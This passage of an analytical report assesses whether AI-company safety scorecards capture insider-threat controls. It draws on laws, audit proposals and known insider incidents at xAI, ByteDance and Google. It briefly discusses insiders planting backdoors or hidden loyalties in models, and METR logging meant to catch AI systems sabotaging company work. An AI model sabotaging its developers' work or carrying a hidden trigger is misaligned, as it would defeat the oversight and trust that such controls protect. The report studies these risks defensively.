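The AI Act also gives the Commission enforcement powers that no private auditor has, and these took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a company and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model, including by requesting access to source code. Officials could in principle ask for the approval records behind a training run. But the law does not provide for routine inspections of staff controls, and the Commission does not have to publish everything it learns, so an inspection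 could improve a company's security without giving graders any new evidence.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Each company may decide how much detail to give.

The law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised two approvals for each change and skipped the second for 50 changes, a court might find one violation or 50, so the maximum fine could be $1 million or $50 million. The state's attorney general enforces the law and would first have to learn about the missing approvals. The law does not require an outside audit or provide for routine inspections.

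The fines may not apply to the promises that graders score. OpenAI identifies its governance framework as the one California requires, but its commitments to publish audit summaries and require multi-person approval for infrastructure changes are in its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also handles the California requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and this ban could apply to claims in any document. But a company might still go unpunished for breaking a promise made outside the framework California requires.

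New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like the California law, it relies mainly on disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists it among the laws that build on companies' safety frameworks.

An Illinois bill would go further by requiring a third-party audit of security safeguards every year, according to CPO Magazine. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when CIO Dive covered it in 2026. The audits' value for assessing insider threats would depend on whether auditors had to examine controls on staff and model training.

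| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can examine a company | What graders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Public summaries of frameworks |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general, in a case over a suspected violation | Published frameworks |
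| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State authorities | Published frameworks, once the law applies |
| Illinois audit bill | Passed by legislators; awaiting signature when CIO Dive reported on it | An outside auditor, every year | Depends on what the auditor or company must publish |

### Staff disclosures

Employees are often the first people who could notice that a company's claim is false. An engineer whose change went into a training run without a second approval knows the rule requiring one failed, even if the company's policy and last audit suggest otherwise.

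Anthropic gives its employees some means of checking its security claims. It promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. An employee who knows that a described safeguard doesn't exist can report this anonymously. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of possible violations, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. The company may tell the public about a substantiated report that involves a serious safety risk, but does not have to.

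Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted reports to all regular-clearance staff. It narrowed access because some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. This is sensible protection against leaks, but fewer people can now compare the unredacted reports with what they see at work.

OpenAI also lets any employee report possible violations of its *Preparedness Framework*. The AI Safety Index grades reporting policies like this, but even a good one helps outsiders only if the report leaves the company. California's new protections for warning the authorities about catastrophic risks apply to employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer working on training code might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

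Outsiders can survey a company's staff instead of waiting for someone to come forward. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. A similar anonymous survey could ask engineers whether they had changed training code in the past month without a second approval. Their answers could be mistaken, and someone who had tampered with a model would lie. But if a third of the engineers answered yes, it would be hard to believe a company's claim that every change needs a second approval.

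### How much a claim should change a reader's mind

Security claims are more reliable when an auditor has checked them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of 200 companies require two approvals for changes to training code. Of those 100, 90 claim to have the rule. So do 60 of the other 100, perhaps because they have a written policy that nobody follows. Only 60% of the 150 claims are true. If an auditor then examines every claim, passing all the true ones and catching 80% of the false ones, about 88% of the claims that pass are true.

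| | Companies with the rule | Companies without it | Chance that a company has the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any claim | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Company claims the rule | 90 | 60 | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Claim passes the audit | 90 | 12 | 90 / 102 = 88% |

The claim raises a reader's confidence that the company has the rule from 50% to only 60%, because companies without the rule make the claim nearly as often as companies with it. Passing the audit then raises that confidence to 88%, because a company without the rule has only a one in five chance of passing.

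These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of false claims, but the calculation shows what would change the result. If the auditor examined only customer products, not training code, true and false claims would pass equally often, and the reader's confidence should stay at 60%. An auditor who caught only 20% of false claims would raise it to 65%.

The same calculation applies to companies that say nothing. In the example, 10 companies with the rule and 40 without it are silent, so a silent company has a 20% chance of having the rule, and a scorecard could reasonably mark it down. But if companies are secretive about security, perhaps only 30% of those with the rule and 20% of those without it would claim to have it. A claim would then still raise the chance that a company has the rule from 50% to 60%, but silence would lower it only to 47%, which is almost no evidence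 either way.

Fines could make claims more reliable without an audit. If fear of a penalty meant that only 20% of companies without a security rule claimed to have it, down from 60%, and honest companies made the claim as often as before, a claim alone would raise a reader's confidence that the company has the rule to 82%. But honest companies might also say less. If only 45% of companies with the rule and 10% of those without it made the claim, it would be just as convincing, but most companies with good controls would be silent and get no credit from graders.

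### Proposals for auditing frontier companies

Anthropic and OpenAI support more outside scrutiny in principle. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and judge whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could fill this role voluntarily until governments arrange it. OpenAI wants governments to set security requirements for developers and support independent assessments. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and neither company has promised to submit its staff controls to an audit on those terms.

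METR wants outsiders to periodically assess the risks from every developer's internal use of AI. It has also proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst incidents involving AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Giving outsiders the same access would help if a company suspected that an employee had planted a backdoor, since the company's own investigators might report to that employee.

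Business customers could also ask for a statement of defined scope from a named assessor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, as State of AI suggests. It argues that established security audits began when buyers stopped accepting sellers' word. Its proposal is about claims that a model has dangerous capabilities. It concedes that experts disagree on how to measure those capabilities, that nobody accredits the assessors, and that every extra person with access to dangerous findings could leak them.

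Those objections are weaker for controls on staff. Checking whether two people approved a change is ordinary audit work and does not require seeing a model's dangerous outputs. It is harder to confirm that the records are complete and unedited, especially if the suspect is an executive.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes measures that would create some of the records needed to check security claims. Before using a model that can greatly speed up AI research, a company would log and oversee changes to code and data. For models capable of sabotage, it would also periodically search its code and training data for signs of interference. METR wrote these measures to stop AI systems from sabotaging a company's work, but the logs would also record changes by human engineers.

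An auditor could publish how many changes to training code and data they sampled, how many of those had approval from two people, which systems the audit covered, and whether executives could bypass the two-person rule. A grader could score these four facts, and an attacker would learn little from them.

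## Known insider incidents compared with the grades

If the scorecards measure protection against insiders, companies with poor grades should have more insider incidents. Four publicly known cases allow a rough comparison: tampering at xAI and ByteDance, theft at Google, and alleged theft at xAI. Only the Google case has led to a conviction. Most public information about the other three comes from the companies themselves.

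### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Early on 14 May, another change made Grok bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI called this change unauthorised too.

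xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). A review process therefore existed by May, and it failed. xAI disclosed neither who made the change nor how, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee exploited a flaw, had permission to skip the review, or was acting for someone senior. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

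The company began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and invited the public to review each change, IT-Online reported. This makes approved changes easier to follow, but someone could still secretly alter the live prompt without updating the public copy.

xAI also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, members of Congress asked the company which checks it had actually introduced. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) shows that two months after the promise, even lawmakers did not know whether xAI had kept it.

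According to xAI, in May the employee changed Grok's prompt rather than its weights, so the company could undo the change without retraining the model. Users noticed almost immediately because the answers were strange. A hidden loyalty with a secret trigger would be much harder to spot and remove.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

The ByteDance case is closer to a failure of training integrity. The Chinese company, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training, according to Fortune (2024). It confirmed the firing only after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media.

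ByteDance dismissed the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. It alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported these allegations before the court had heard the case.

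ByteDance said the tampering affected one research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects. If its account is accurate, an intern working on the project was able to interfere with training for two months. Two-person approval of code changes seems to have been missing or to have failed, although ByteDance has not explained how the intern made the changes. It does not appear to have announced any new controls.

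The alleged tampering was sabotage, which is easier to notice than a backdoor.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Court records describe the Google case in much more detail. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported.

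Google had several of the controls that a scorecard might look for. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged certain transfers out of its network and used automated tools and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. One check compared where an employee logged in with where they had scanned their badge. Google also limited network access for staff travelling in China.

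Prosecutors alleged that Ding evaded immediate detection by copying text into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. He spent about five months of that period in China, where he helped raise money for one start-up.

Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding used a second account. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads about three weeks later, 19 months after the first one. By then it had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and reviewed surveillance footage, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's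 badge at the office while Ding was in China.

The logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but nobody had searched them thoroughly after the first warning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the statement by then, so a fuller search in early December might have prevented the download.

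The two sides disagreed about how tightly Google restricted access. The indictment stated that only employees whose jobs required the information could reach it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. The jury still convicted him. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is a much lower standard than being able to stop a determined insider.

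In January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

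*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He was considering whether Ding had worked with a government, not how good Google's security was. Still, it is worrying that such a theft went unnoticed for so long, since a better-organised insider would presumably be harder to catch.

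Google said it cooperated with investigators. It does not appear to have said publicly what it changed afterwards.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

The other theft case is unproven. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accuses Xuechen Li, a former engineer, of breaking his confidentiality agreement. Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had access "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack", according to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He had just sold about $7 million of xAI stock.

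According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and then certified that he had returned or deleted all company data. xAI says its security team noticed irregularities in a routine check, as NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* reported.

If this is accurate, monitoring detected the copying too late to stop it, and Li had more access than any one engineer is likely to need. The alleged deletions are also a reason to keep logs where the employees they cover can't edit them. xAI does not appear to have announced any changes to staff access.

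In September 2025, a federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order against Li. According to Bloomberg Government's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer had conceded that the order was coming but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The order restricts Li while the case continues and does not establish that he stole anything.

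xAI sued OpenAI separately, and in June 2026 a judge dismissed that case for the second time. She found that xAI had portrayed "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported. Her decision was about OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took the files.

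### What the grades showed before and after

| Case | Relevant grades before the incident | Relevant grades afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2022 to December 2023 | No security score from any of the five scorecards | AI Lab Watch: 5% for extreme security; SaferAI: 25% for containment; White House scorecard: 33% for weight security |
| ByteDance, June and July 2024 | None | None |
| xAI, February and May 2025 (Grok) | AI Safety Index: D- overall | AI Safety Index, July 2025: D overall and D+ for Safety Frameworks |
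| xAI, July 2025 (Li, alleged) | AI Safety Index: D overall; AI Lab Watch: 0% for extreme security | SaferAI: 0% for containment; AI Safety Index, July 2026: F overall |

The grades cannot be tested against two of the four cases. None of the five scorecards covers ByteDance. Ding had finished most of his uploads before the first scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, appeared in October 2023. The index did not add its indicator on model theft until 2025.

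The xAI cases look better for the graders, since the AI Safety Index would already have given readers a low opinion of the company, but the Index gave little warning of these particular problems. The July 2025 edition, which the Future of Life Institute published eight days before Li's alleged copying, advised xAI to assess more risks, improve its draft safety framework and publish a whistleblowing policy. None of this advice addressed who could change Grok's prompt or copy the company's code.

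The same edition gave xAI a C+ for Information Sharing, its best grade in any domain. That domain includes an indicator on publishing system prompts, which xAI had started doing because of the May incident. xAI's response to a security failure may therefore have raised this grade, though outsiders can't confirm this.

The 2026 Index included the Grok changes in its evidence on transparency. xAI's overall grade fell to an F in that edition, but the Future of Life Institute's main criticisms were that xAI lacked a meaningful safety team and did too little testing for dangerous capabilities. The new indicator on major safety incidents covers harm caused by AI systems, so it does not cover an employee stealing code.

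SaferAI and the White House scorecard both rely on companies' own publications, so court cases and press reports could not affect their scores. Wang and colleagues gave Google no point for insider-threat detection, although the Ding indictment had described Google's monitoring a year earlier. Giving Google the point might also have been misleading, because that monitoring missed nearly a year of uploads.

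The stolen Google material also falls outside the indicators that cover only model weights. Ding took chip designs and data-centre software, which could help a competitor train its own models without obtaining Google's.

### Why four cases cannot validate a scorecard

All three incidents that followed a relevant grade were at xAI. The same managers, culture and controls may have contributed to all of them, so they are not three independent tests of the grades.

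A low grade before an incident is also weak evidence that the grades predict incidents when low grades are common. AI Lab Watch gave xAI zero for security shortly before the alleged theft, but it also gave zero to four of the other six companies. A company chosen at random from the seven would have had a 71% chance of having a zero. In the July 2025 Index, xAI ranked fourth of seven, and a randomly chosen company would have had a 57% chance of ranking that low or lower.

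Even if a scorecard predicted insider incidents well, it would take a long time to confirm this. Suppose it graded five companies well and five poorly, and each poorly graded company had a 20% chance of a publicly known insider incident in a year, compared with 10% for each well graded one. These rates are invented, but a scorecard that identified companies with twice the risk would be impressive.

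| Result after one year | Probability |
|---|---|
| More of the poorly graded companies have an incident | 49% |
| The two groups have equal numbers | 34% |
| More of the well graded companies have an incident | 17% |

The grades would look right in only about half of all years, even though they were informative. Researchers would need about 200 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. With five companies per group, that would take 40 years, and the companies and their controls would have changed many times by then.

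The number of known incidents is also a poor measure of how many occur. Suppose one company has four insider incidents and detects three, while another has eight and detects two. If both report everything they find, the first appears to have the worse record, although it had half as many incidents and much better monitoring. A grader who deducted points for each reported incident would penalize the first company for detecting more of them.

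The record is also skewed by how incidents become public. The public found out about Ding because prosecutors charged him, and about Li because xAI sued. Grok's users could see the effects of the prompt changes, and ByteDance confirmed its incident after posts about it appeared on social media. If a company quietly fires someone or never notices the tampering, the incident stays out of the record. No hidden loyalty in a frontier model is publicly known, but that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

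### Do outside ratings predict ordinary breaches?

Outsiders have had more success with conventional cybersecurity, where they can measure more and learn from many more breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues tested whether they could forecast organisations' security incidents without their cooperation. Most of the researchers were at universities, but two had ties to QuadMetrics, a start-up that assessed companies' cyber risk, so the study was not completely independent of the ratings business.

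"Cloudy with a Chance of Breach" collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Some revealed poor management, such as misconfigured servers, and others recorded spam, phishing and scanning that came from the network. The paper trained a statistical model on these measurements and tested it against more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. The model correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not.

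This is strong evidence that outside measurements can help predict breaches, but a warning about any one organisation would often be wrong. If 50 out of 1,000 organisations had an incident in a given year, the model would flag 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, so only 32% of the flagged organisations would have an incident.

The AI scorecards have fewer cases than the study and a different kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues observed how networks behaved, while the AI graders mostly read what companies write. Network measurements would not show how well a company guards against insiders, because outsiders can detect a misconfigured server but not a missing second approval on a training run.
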